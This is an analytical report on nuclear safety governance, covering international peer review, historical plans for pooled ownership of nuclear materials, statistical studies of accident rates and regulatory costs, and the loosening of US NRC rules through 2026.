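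GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010) provides the fullest evidence on the convention. It surveyed 64 parties and received completed answers from 32, which together ran more than 92 percent of the world's reactors. Nearly all of these 32 thought the treaty had helped strengthen safety, in their own country and elsewhere. They valued the duty to have an independent regulator. They also valued having to write the national report, because officials have to think through even routine procedures when they know foreign colleagues will read about them.

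GAO also found specific changes. Representatives of China and Pakistan said the convention had influenced their governments to make their regulators more independent and effective. Contacts from the review meetings led Russia and Finland to work on better communication between their plant operators. After other countries questioned its 2008 report, the United States agreed only to discuss stricter radiation limits with its states and plant owners. All of this evidence comes from officials describing a process they take part in, but it still has some value, particularly the Chinese and Pakistani statements, because governments do not usually credit a treaty with improving their own institutions.

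But half of the same officials said the lack of any measure of progress limited the convention's usefulness, and half said a shortage of money or staff had limited their attendance. About two-thirds opposed letting the public watch the meetings, arguing that countries speak more freely in private. That is plausible, but closed meetings also mean that voters and journalists rarely learn what the reviewers thought, so almost all the pressure comes from other regulators.

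Japan is the strongest evidence that the reviews can miss a serious fault. The IAEA's 2007 mission accepted that Japan's regulator was independent, but parliament's inquiry later called it captured by the industry it regulated. Japan was also one of eight countries that posted their 2005 national reports on the IAEA's website but not their 2008 ones. Publishing the 2008 report might have made no difference, since the reports were self-assessments and the regulator and the utilities had agreed not to ask about the problem.

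An OSART mission might not have caught it either. The standard subjects for an operating plant are leadership, training, operations, maintenance, technical support, learning from experience, radiation protection, chemistry, emergency planning and accident management. A team could have criticized Fukushima's preparations for a blackout under the last two, but the list doesn't include whether the site is high enough above the sea.

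Peer review therefore seems to work best where the host wants to improve and a visitor can see the problem, but it works badly where the host has decided there is no problem. The owners of the plants that most need a review are the least likely to invite one. The director general proposed random reviews after Fukushima to address this, but the member states rejected them.

### The 1946 plan for international ownership

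The idea of pooled ownership is older than the power reactor. Early in 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, for a policy on the international control of atomic energy. The committee handed the work to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of the ideas. The board's report came out in March and became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

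The board started from the problem that atomic power and atomic bombs require much the same materials and plants until a late stage. If countries kept those plants and merely promised not to misuse them, inspectors would have to prove that owners who knew the plants far better than they did had bad intentions, and every government would suspect its rivals of getting as close to a bomb as the rules allowed. The board concluded that inspecting national plants could not provide security by itself.

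The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed dividing the field into dangerous and safe activities. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium supplies, and would own and run the plants that enrich uranium or produce plutonium. Any country found running such a plant would be in breach, whatever it said the plant was for, so nobody would have to prove intent. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if the arrangement broke down and governments seized them, no country would have a large head start.

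Countries and companies could keep the safe activities under license. These included research reactors, and power reactors that used fuel the authority had "denatured" to make it hard to turn into a bomb. Denaturing turned out to protect much less than the board had hoped. Even the boldest plan on record, which some proposals for international AI bodies take as a model, would have left some power reactors in national or private hands.

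President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it before taking it to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He added guaranteed punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as the controls took effect. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and set up controls afterward. It wanted to keep its veto, and its delegates later objected that international ownership of mines and factories would interfere in national economies. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect without Soviet agreement.

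### Smaller pools

In December 1953 President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal, for an agency that would store and distribute uranium contributed by governments. This became the IAEA. Article XII of its Statute, in force since 1957, still lets the agency require a country to deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium with it "in order to prevent stockpiling". The article covers projects that the agency assists, and others where governments ask for it to apply. The agency has never used this power. The main suppliers preferred to sell reactors and fuel directly, so few large projects went through the agency. From 1978 to 1982 a group of experts tried to design an international plutonium storage system based on this article, but could not agree on how a country would get its plutonium back.

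Euratom's members went further in law by making special fissile materials, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community under Article 86 of their 1957 treaty. But Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's other obligations. A utility buys its fuel, burns it and bears the loss if the price falls. The Community has formal title to the fuel, but the treaty does not transfer ownership of any reactors.

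The newest pool is the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, proposed it in 2006 with $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett, and governments contributed about twice as much. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for one large reactor's core. A country whose commercial supply has failed for political reasons can buy some at the market price if it is complying with an IAEA inspection agreement. The bank's backers hoped that countries with a guaranteed supply would see less need for their own enrichment plants, which can also make bomb material.

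| Scheme | What the international body would own or hold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch, 1946 | Uranium supplies, enrichment plants, reactors that make plutonium | No agreement |
| IAEA Statute, 1957 | Surplus plutonium and enriched uranium | Power never used |
| Euratom Treaty, 1957 | Formal title to civil plutonium and enriched uranium | In force, with little effect on who controls the fuel |
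| IAEA fuel bank, approved 2010 | 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | Stocked in late 2019 |

Weapons were the main concern in each case. The proposers said so for the 1946 plan and the fuel bank, and the IAEA Statute's reference to stockpiling suggests the same concern. Euratom is less clear because its founders also wanted secure energy and equal access to fuel. But its property right covers only material subject to inspection against diversion, and exempts material for a member's own military program. The treaty's rules on radiation and health are in a different chapter.

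The dates also fit this reading. No nuclear power station existed in 1946. A research reactor at Chalk River in Canada was badly damaged in 1952, but neither 1957 text cites accidents as a reason for holding fuel internationally. The IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in December 2010, three months before Fukushima.

### Why accidents did not revive the idea

The documents are clearer about the principle of national control than about the reasons for it. The preamble to the Convention on Nuclear Safety reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. In 2010 the State Department told GAO that the convention was never meant to have the power to close reactors. Such statements show that governments wanted to keep control, but not that anyone considered international ownership after an accident and rejected it. Proposals in the main negotiations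 after Chernobyl and Fukushima went no further than compulsory standards and inspections, so most explanations of why international ownership stayed off the agenda have to be inferences.

The most convincing argument starts from the reasoning of Acheson's consultants in 1946. A government that owns a nuclear plant might secretly want weapons, and taking the plant away removes the opportunity to make them. Accidents are different because no owner wants a meltdown, which destroys the plant and may ruin the company. Outsiders can therefore expect some cooperation from the owner, so advice and inspection look much more promising than they did to the consultants. This argument has a limit, since TEPCO did not want a meltdown either and still put off building a higher seawall.

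The investigations also found faults in training, equipment and regulation that a country could fix without changing who owned its plants. The accidents did not suggest which kind of owner would be safer, since private utilities ran Three Mile Island and Fukushima and a state ministry ran Chernobyl. An international owner would have had its own budgets and production targets, and it would still have needed a regulator. If the IAEA had both owned and regulated the plants, it would have had the kind of conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission.

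Commercial stakes were far higher by 2010 than in 1946. In 1946 an international authority would mostly have taken over plants that the American government was offering to give up. By 2010 there were 437 power reactors supplying electricity in 29 countries, and many had private shareholders. The evidence for this explanation is indirect but fairly strong. Governments with old reactors fought the Swiss amendment, which might have cost them some upgrades, and it is hard to believe they would have fought less to keep the reactors themselves.

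Liability would have been a further obstacle, though there is little sign that negotiators got far enough to discuss it. The main liability treaties, adopted in the 1960s, make a plant's operator alone responsible for damage to the public, so an international operator would have needed its members to back it financially. By March 2015, TEPCO had paid about $40 billion in compensation, roughly a hundred times the IAEA's annual regular budget.

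We should not rely too heavily on any of these explanations, because pooling mostly failed even when the motive was fear of nuclear war. That fear produced only a rejected plan, an unused power, a formal title and enough fuel for one reactor. Accidents gave governments a weaker reason to pool than the fear of war, and they had already refused then.

Governments cite sovereignty as their reason for leaving nuclear safety to national control and peer review. The concern is real, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because many of them have given up a good deal of sovereignty to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. At Fukushima Daiichi before the tsunami, for example, IAEA inspectors had a legal right to enter the plant and check that no nuclear material was missing, but no international body had the right to inspect its defenses against the sea.

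## Statistical studies of safety, cost and construction

A case history can show that an accident led to new rules, but not whether the rules made reactors safer, how much they added to the cost of a plant, or how many plants went unbuilt because of them. Researchers have tried to measure all three effects, with plenty of data on cost and construction but very little on severe accidents.

### Accident rates

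Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, assembled an accident dataset 75 percent larger than the previous best. They searched English-language sources, such as news reports and utility filings, for events at any kind of nuclear site that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They ranked the events by cost in 2013 dollars, counting cleanup, evacuation, lost output, fines and insurance claims, plus $6 million for each death. They did not use INES ratings because many events had none and the rest matched the costs badly. Fukushima would have needed a rating of 10.6 to fit the pattern of the other events, but the maximum is 7.

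*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), the peer-reviewed version, covers 216 events. Its main results use the 104 that cost at least $20 million, because smaller ones often go unreported. The annual rate of these events per operating reactor has fallen substantially since the 1960s. It dropped sharply around the time of Chernobyl and has since stayed at about 0.003, or roughly one event a year worldwide.

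Dividing incident counts by the number of reactors makes a large difference. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives raw counts of 0.55 incidents a year before Three Mile Island, 3.6 a year from then until Chernobyl, and slightly more than 2 a year afterward. The world had many more reactors after 1979, and operators were probably reporting more of their mishaps, so the sixfold rise does not mean that safety became six times worse.

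The median cost of accidents above the $20 million threshold also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, according to the 2015 paper. But the worst accidents became far more expensive, and Chernobyl and Fukushima together account for 84 percent of the damage in the dataset. Wheatley and colleagues conclude that the reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed medium-sized accidents but may have encouraged extreme ones, which they call "dragon kings".

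The fall in accident frequency is much better supported than the claim about extreme accidents, which rests mainly on Chernobyl and Fukushima. The Soviet Union had largely ignored the lessons of Three Mile Island, and those lessons had little to do with tsunamis, so neither disaster provides much evidence about what the American reforms did. The timing of the drop around Chernobyl is also only suggestive, because growth in the world's reactor fleet slowed soon afterward and staff at the average plant therefore had more experience.

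American plants also ran more steadily. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that the US average stayed around 60 percent until 1985 and reached 90 percent by 2000. A plant that frequently breaks down can't reach 90 percent. But capacity factor is an indirect measure of safety, because managers can also raise output for a while by postponing repairs.

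### What zero or one core melt can show

Severe accidents are so rare that even a long record leaves the underlying risk uncertain. Suppose a country runs 100 reactors for ten years, or 1,000 reactor-years, and each reactor has the same small chance *r* of a meltdown each year. The probability of no meltdown in *N* reactor-years is then about e^(−*rN*).

If *r* were 3 in 1,000, the country would still have a 5 percent chance of a decade without a core melt, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. Such a decade therefore rules out little except risks above roughly 1 in 330 per reactor-year. The table applies the same 5 percent cutoff at both ends. Its last row uses the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, which counts three significant accidents in more than 18,500 reactor-years.

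| Record | Simple estimate per reactor-year | Range the record allows |
|---|---|---|
| No melts in 1,000 reactor-years | 0 | 0 to 1 in 330 |
| One melt in 1,000 reactor-years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 19,500 to 1 in 210 |
| Three accidents in 18,500 reactor-years | 1 in 6,200 | 1 in 22,600 to 1 in 2,400 |

The first two ranges overlap heavily, so a country with one melt may well have safer reactors than a country with none.

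If a reform cut the risk tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the chance of a decade without a core melt would rise from 37 percent to 90 percent. Such a decade would therefore favor the view that the reform worked, but only by about 2.5 to 1. The fleet would have to run for about thirty years without a melt before the old risk looked implausible, and by then the reactors, the staff and the rules would all have changed.

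For a world fleet of 440 reactors, the last row implies an accident about every 14 years, but the data are consistent with anything from five to fifty years. Even the count of three depends on definitions. Three reactors melted at Fukushima. The list also leaves out the 1969 accident at Lucens, a small Swiss reactor, which *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) rates at INES Level 5. The calculation also treats a Soviet RBMK and a modern Western reactor as equally dangerous.

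Engineers' own estimates are much lower. Engineers work out how a plant could fail, give each step a probability, and combine the results. Csereklyei cites figures from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million per reactor-year. Wheatley and colleagues report that specialists in the method told critics that most such studies cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant. That is a fair defense of the method, but it means the published figures may leave out the risk from external events such as tsunamis.

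Smaller events offer more data. French operators report about 12,000 a year, of which 600 to 800 count as significant for safety. Wheatley and colleagues want regulators to collect data on near misses systematically, so that analysts can estimate how often a small failure grows into a large one. Someone would still have to judge how close each event came to disaster.

### How much of the cost was regulation?

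Cohen blamed regulatory ratcheting for a fourfold rise in the cost of American plants. In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, Cohen gives the example of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which finished two reactors at Peach Bottom in 1974 for an average of $382 million each and its second reactor at Limerick in 1988 for $2.9 billion, 7.6 times as much. Consumer prices rose by a factor of about 2.4 in between, so the real increase was a little over threefold. Cohen said that this pattern had no exceptions and concluded that incompetence could not explain it.

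The argument rules out a few bad managers as the cause, but not problems that affected the whole industry at once. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, point out that interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, and that companies had started building some reactors with as little as 10 percent of the design finished. A company that builds from an incomplete design will have to redo work whether or not the regulator changes anything.

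The best evidence for Cohen's side comes from Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), who compared reactor costs across several countries. They used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built in one night, with no interest to pay. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* summarizes their finding that in the United States, reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Because overnight cost excludes interest, the article attributes the cost difference to physical rework and redesign.

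Some of it surely was. But Cohen estimated that the accident's direct lessons added only a few percent to costs, and the later plants differed from the earlier ones in other ways. By the time the later plants were under construction, utilities had too much capacity. Utilities normally aim for 15 to 20 percent more than peak demand, but Koomey and Hultman calculate that from 1975 to 1984 the national margin was between 30 and 41 percent. A utility that doesn't need a plant yet has a reason to build it slowly, but it still has to pay supervisors and engineers for as long as construction lasts.

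The comparison between countries suggests that rising costs are not inherent in nuclear power. It also makes it harder to attribute those costs simply to accidents and the regulation that followed, because France, Germany and Britain had rising costs and delays too, without an accident like Three Mile Island. Rules that changed during construction, a problem Muntzing had described in 1973, seem to have hurt American builders most.

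In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues used five decades of data to divide the cost of American plants into components and model what had made each one change. They found that later plants of a given type cost more than the first, even though costs usually fall as builders gain experience. More than half of the increase came from "soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers on site.

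The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Costs*, which appears to describe the same research, emphasizes a fall in productivity, measured as the amount of steel and concrete workers put in place in a given time. It attributes about 30 percent of that fall to safety regulation. Regulation's share of the cost increase may differ, since a rule can also require more steel, or more engineers to check it.

The effects of safety rules, poor productivity and bad management are hard to separate in a construction budget. If a crew waits for an inspector to approve a weld, the delay is recorded as low productivity. If engineers start building with an unfinished design and the regulator objects to the rest of it, both have contributed to the rework. The 30 percent figure may therefore understate the effect of regulation, while Cohen's approach, which attributes nearly all cost growth beyond inflation to regulation,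 overstates it.

In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Ted Nordhaus, one of Lovering's coauthors, accuses progressive supporters of nuclear power of denying that regulation raised costs because admitting it would oblige them to support regulatory reform. That political motive may explain why some people prefer one estimate to another, but it doesn't show which estimate is right.

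### Where the 72 percent comes from

A 2025 Just Security article, republished in part by the think tank CNAS as *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), warns that an AI disaster could turn the public against the technology. It says that Three Mile Island "was associated with a 72 percent decline in nuclear reactor construction globally" and that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl.

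The article credits the first figure only to "statistical analysis". The most likely source of both figures is *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann, 2011), a study of 123 countries from 1965 to 2000. Its abstract says that major accidents substantially reduced the probability of construction, especially in democracies and in countries that had not yet invested in nuclear power. The abstract gives no percentages, so the source of the figures remains unconfirmed.

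Fuhrmann used a logit model, which estimates how various conditions change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a country builds reactors. If the article's 72 percent figure comes from Fuhrmann, it is a fall in that probability, not in the number of reactors built, as the article implies. The two are different because a few countries build most reactors.

Other researchers have measured the effect differently, and they disagree about Three Mile Island.

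| Study | Countries | What it measures | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | 123 | Probability that a country builds | Large fall | Large fall |
| Csereklyei | 31 | Capacity of reactors started each year | No clear worldwide effect | Clear fall, fading in some regions |
| Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) | 34 | Yearly change in operating reactors | Not estimated | 0.3 to 0.7 fewer per country per year |

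Csereklyei studied how much nuclear capacity each country began building each year from 1965 to 2009, controlling for its energy use and the capacity it had started the year before. The estimated effect of Three Mile Island was close to zero. Chernobyl had a large estimated effect, equivalent to new construction falling by very roughly half, although that conversion is unreliable because most countries started nothing in most years. In some groups of countries, Chernobyl's effect wore off after ten to thirty years.

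The study leaves out nearly all the plants that companies abandoned during construction after Three Mile Island. Those plants had been started before the accident, so omitting them makes the earlier boom look smaller and the later fall less steep. Csereklyei also estimated how long each accident's effect lasted by running 30,504 regressions for each country and choosing among them. A search that large can find patterns that are partly due to chance.

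### The collapse before the accident

American reactor orders had already fallen by 95 percent in the five years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Construction starts worldwide had also been falling since 1977. Comparing the average year before the accident with the average year after it will show a large drop even if the accident changed nothing, because the earlier average includes the boom years.

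Hultman and Koomey (2013) similarly note that 40 percent of the reactors American companies canceled between 1960 and 2010 were canceled before the accident. Demand for electricity grew about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, then slowed to around 3 percent, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered.

Poberejsky and Gex reply that the other 60 percent came afterward, and that the later cancellations were of a different kind. Companies had abandoned only three reactors under construction before Three Mile Island, but they abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. A company loses far more by abandoning a half-built plant than by cancelling an order, so conditions had clearly worsened.

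The accident is an obvious possible cause, but interest rates were also at their highest in those years, and there were large surpluses of generating capacity. Three Mile Island probably helped end projects that were already in financial trouble and had much less effect on new orders, which had almost stopped. It is not credible that the accident alone caused a 72 percent fall in the United States, because so few reactors were still being ordered there.

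### Chernobyl and the politics of new plants

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, make the strongest case that an accident changed the course of the industry. They compared the yearly change in each country's number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl. Growth fell much more in democracies, by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country per year, than elsewhere. In 1985 democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors.

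The timing alone doesn't show that Chernobyl caused the number of operating reactors to level off. During the 1970s, utilities had ordered most of the reactors that opened in the mid-1980s. Once those plants were finished, the number would have leveled off anyway, because American orders had stopped. Chernobyl also affected every country at the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. World oil prices collapsed at about the same time, which made nuclear power less attractive for reasons unrelated to safety.

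A related paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, finds that longer construction delays in democracies drove the slowdown. This partly answers the objection about timing, because an accident in 1986 could delay plants that companies had ordered years earlier, though it could not have prevented the orders.

Makarin and colleagues also found that members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl, a pattern absent before the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches but did not speak more often about other safety issues. Donors choose whom to support, so the American result can't prove that money changed votes. It does suggest that an accident can strengthen opponents with a commercial interest in having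 fewer reactors, however strong or weak the safety case for a particular rule.

### Deaths from doing without reactors

Defenders of nuclear power raise the serious objection that the regulatory ratchet may have caused more deaths than it prevented if it made reactors too expensive to build and utilities burned coal instead. Air pollution from burning coal, oil and gas kills people every year, even without accidents. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear power* repeats an estimate that reactors had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution. By comparison, Csereklyei reports that the World Health Organization expected about 2,200 radiation deaths among the roughly 200,000 workers who cleaned up after Chernobyl.

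Estimates of the harm from reactors that were never built vary widely because each depends on assumptions about what would otherwise have happened. Poberejsky and Gex used synthetic control, which compares the United States with a weighted average of other countries that resembles it before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and treats any later gap as the accident's effect. They conclude that without the accident the country would have about 200 more reactors and would have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths.

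That scenario requires reactors about three times as powerful as the real ones, supplying 94 percent of today's generating capacity. It also assumes that American utilities would have kept pace with other countries' building programs, even though they already had far more capacity than they needed. The estimate works better as an upper limit on what a successful nuclear industry could have done than as a measure of what one accident prevented.

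*Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's* (2017) extrapolates from the falling costs of the industry's first years and suggests that nuclear power could now cost around a tenth of what it does. It dates the break in the trend to the late 1960s, more than ten years before Three Mile Island. If that date is right, the three famous accidents did not cause the break.

Makarin and colleagues estimate that the decline in nuclear construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. They used satellite measurements to relate nuclear plants to nearby air pollution, then applied a standard estimate of how pollution shortens lives. They warn against taking the total literally. The total also counts the whole decline as an effect of the accident, though part of it may have been due to cheap oil and the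 collapse in plant orders in the 1970s.

Closures of working plants provide firmer evidence because they involve real reactors rather than hypothetical ones. Makarin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha of Germany, which closed half its nuclear plants after Fukushima. Fossil fuel plants filled much of the gap, and the extra pollution cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They also cite research on the closure of a large American plant in 2012, after which gas plants in the same state made up the shortfall at higher cost and with more carbon dioxide emissions. However, Germany's reactors closed because of a political decision, not because stricter rules had made them too expensive to run, so the harm is evidence against the phase-out rather than against tighter regulation.

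### Did stricter rules also keep plants open?

Supporters of strict regulation reply that safer plants are more reliable, and that reliable plants stay open. The rise in American capacity factors added a lot of electricity without new plants. If 100 reactors go from running at 60 percent of capacity to 90 percent, the extra electricity equals the output of 50 more reactors running at 60 percent.

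It is unclear how much credit the post-accident reforms deserve. Blandford and May observed that operators favored safety lessons that also improved efficiency, so safety and output plausibly improved for some of the same reasons. Davis and Wolfram, cited by Makarin and colleagues, credit the deregulation of electricity markets in the late 1990s with making nuclear plants more efficient. Hausman found that this did not detectably reduce safety. Deregulation came too late to explain most of the rise between 1985 and 2000, so the training, procedures and peer inspections introduced after 1979 may have contributed.

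This reply works for existing plants but offers little to anyone hoping to build a new one, because the rules that helped an old reactor run well could make its replacement unaffordable. Makarin and colleagues find that, with few new plants opening in democracies, owners ran old reactors past their planned retirement dates, and that these reactors had more accidents. If tighter rules contributed to the shortage of new plants, they may have improved each reactor but left countries with older and less safe reactors overall than they would otherwise have had.

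However, a rule that prevents a meltdown also prevents the political reaction to it. Accidents caused much of the harm that these studies attribute to lost nuclear power, by frightening voters, encouraging opportunistic lobbying and leading governments to phase out reactors. Stricter rules before Chernobyl or Fukushima might have saved reactors elsewhere.

No study cited here weighs all of this together. Makarin and colleagues could not put a value on the meltdowns avoided by running fewer reactors, and Wheatley and colleagues did not count the pollution from whatever would replace the reactors they studied. Neither study has a figure for how much a given rule reduces the chance of a severe accident, and three accidents in 18,500 reactor-years are too few to estimate it.

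## The record of rules loosened after accidents

The United States has a long record for the persistence test, because its utilities began campaigning to limit new requirements soon after Three Mile Island. Some of the changes that followed removed a protection, while others kept the protection but made it cheaper. Officials tend to describe both as efficiency, so each change has to be examined separately.

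### How the backfit rule works

A 1970 rule let regulators order a change to a licensed plant, known as a backfit, if they found that it would add substantial protection, but the staff often required changes without making that finding. GAO blamed the NRC's decentralized structure and disagreement among its staff about what counted as a backfit. The NRC itself had found that some of these changes did not improve safety.

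On October 21, 1985, the NRC added a requirement that a backfit's benefits justify its costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry, sued. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public, and in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what is adequate, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*. The court struck down the 1985 rule because it was ambiguous enough to allow this. The NRC could still weigh costs for improvements beyond the adequate level. It reissued the rule without the ambiguity in 1988, and the court upheld the new version the next year.

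The current version of eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting* requires a documented analysis and two findings before the NRC imposes a backfit. The change must substantially increase overall protection, and that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs at the plant. The NRC can skip both findings if the change brings a plant into compliance with existing rules or the plant's own written commitments, if adequate protection depends on it, or if the agency is redefining what level of protection is adequate. When adequate protection is at stake, the NRC must act regardless of cost.

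The rule covers new staff interpretations as well as new regulations, which stops the NRC from imposing requirements through the informal route that utilities had complained about. Its cost test doesn't apply to backfits from before October 21, 1985, so the Three Mile Island requirements stayed in place, but later ones became harder to add. The rule doesn't require an equivalent analysis for dropping a requirement.

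### One backfit, worked through

Suppose NRC staff want the owner of a reactor with 20 years left on its license to install a backup pump that can survive a flood. The plant complies with its license, and the staff don't think adequate protection depends on the pump, so no exception applies. The staff must therefore show that the pump would improve safety substantially and that the improvement would be worth the money. All the figures below are invented.

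| Step | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a severe release | Falls from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Releases avoided over 20 years | 20 × 2/100,000 = 0.0004 |
| Harm from one release, including health, land and the plant itself | $25 billion |
| Expected benefit | 0.0004 × $25 billion = $10 million |
| Pump and installation | $9 million |
| One week's lost output | $5 million |
| Maintenance over 20 years | $2 million |
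| Total cost | $16 million |

The pump would cut the risk by two-thirds, which the staff might well call substantial, but it fails on cost. If floods were more likely than the staff assumed and the initial risk was 6 in 100,000, the benefit would rise to $25 million and the pump would pass. Nobody knows the chance of a severe release to within a factor of two, so an analyst could honestly reach either answer. Discounting future benefits at 7 percent a year, however, would cut the $10 million benefit roughly in half.

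A real analysis would also include the radiation dose to the workers who install the pump, any added complexity in running the plant, and the burden on NRC staff. Some benefits can't be calculated. The NRC justified part of its 2011 emergency planning rule on qualitative grounds, because a better evacuation plan doesn't change the chance of a core melting.

The NRC can most easily avoid the backfit rule's cost-benefit test by declaring that adequate protection requires the change, as it did for backup equipment and vents after Fukushima. An accident makes that declaration much easier to defend. The rule therefore restricts routine tightening more than tightening after a disaster, which is roughly the opposite of what someone hoping to prevent the disaster would want.

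### A budget threat and a plant rated green

In 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC began grading how well each plant was run through its Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance. Officials scored broad areas such as operations and maintenance, and utilities complained that the scores depended too much on who was scoring. In 1998 the complaints reached Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled the NRC's budget. He later wrote that he had told the agency's chair he was ready to cut the budget by about a third.

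The NRC suspended the grades that year and started the Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000. Utilities report measurements such as unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors carry out a fixed baseline program at every plant. Each measurement and inspection finding gets a color, from green through white and yellow to red, and plants with worse colors get more inspection. The engineering requirements did not change. The public could now see the basis for a rating, so on paper the new process was clearer than the post-accident program it replaced.

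In March 2002, workers repairing cracked tubes at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that in 1977 had come close to the kind of accident that later happened at Three Mile Island, found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the cooling water at that spot. If it had burst, the plant would have had a serious loss of coolant.

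The new system had rated the plant green. NRC staff suspected that it had cracked tubes and, in late 2001, drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by December 31, but the agency let it run until February 16, 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner expense.

The 2000 reforms do not fully explain the failure to catch the corrosion, which had been under way for several years and had also been missed by inspectors under the old system. But the case shows that the color ratings could stay green while a major barrier wasted away, because they covered only what utilities reported and what inspectors happened to look at. Although the near miss caused no release and came during a period of loosening, the NRC kept Davis-Besse closed until 2004 and began requiring regular inspections of reactor lids at similar plants.

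### The vote on floods and earthquakes

Besides ordering portable backup equipment after Fukushima, the NRC told plant owners to use current science to recalculate the floods and earthquakes that could hit their sites. Many of the new estimates were more severe than those the plants' designers had used decades earlier.

NRC staff drafted a permanent rule that would have required plants to protect the backup equipment against the recalculated hazards. On January 24, 2019, the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The majority, Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, thought the staff had not justified it for every plant under the backfit rule. They preferred to address hazards site by site, and many owners had already made improvements. The dissenters, Jeffrey Baran and Stephen Burns, objected that the NRC had spent years establishing what could happen at each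 site and would now let plants prepare for outdated estimates.

The majority had a reasonable legal case, since a uniform requirement would have added little at plants that had already upgraded. But a site-by-site approach makes protection depend on how firmly the agency presses each owner, and Fukushima had shown the danger of a regulator leaving a revised tsunami estimate to the company. The portable equipment, the main American reform after Fukushima, did become a permanent requirement.

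### The 2025 order

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), set deadlines of nine months for proposals and 18 months for final rules. Its goal is to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. Trump argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of doing so, including pollution from other kinds of power plant.

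His evidence was that companies completed 133 of the reactors the government authorized between 1954 and 1978, while only two of those it authorized later had entered commercial operation. But American reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, so the NRC can't be responsible for the whole difference.

The order required the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, limit the design changes it demands during construction, and make its oversight process less burdensome. It also called for staff cuts, though not in every part of the agency. By late 2026 the NRC had finished the smaller changes and was still working on the larger ones.

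| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Baseline safety inspections | 38 percent fewer hours, approved March 2026 |
| Mandatory licensing hearings | More flexible rules, final April 2026 |
| Test data from Energy and War Department reactors | Applicants may rely on it, final October 2026 |
| Contested hearings | Most to finish in about a year, final October 2026 |
| Independent safety committee | Narrower reviews, announced November 2026 |
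| Licensing and siting | Proposed July 2026, final rule due February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed July 2026, final rule due February 2027 |
| Rules for imposing backfits | Changes proposed September 2026, final rule due March 2027 |

The 2027 dates fall after the order's deadline of November 23, 2026. They come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which records the NRC's schedule as of September 1.

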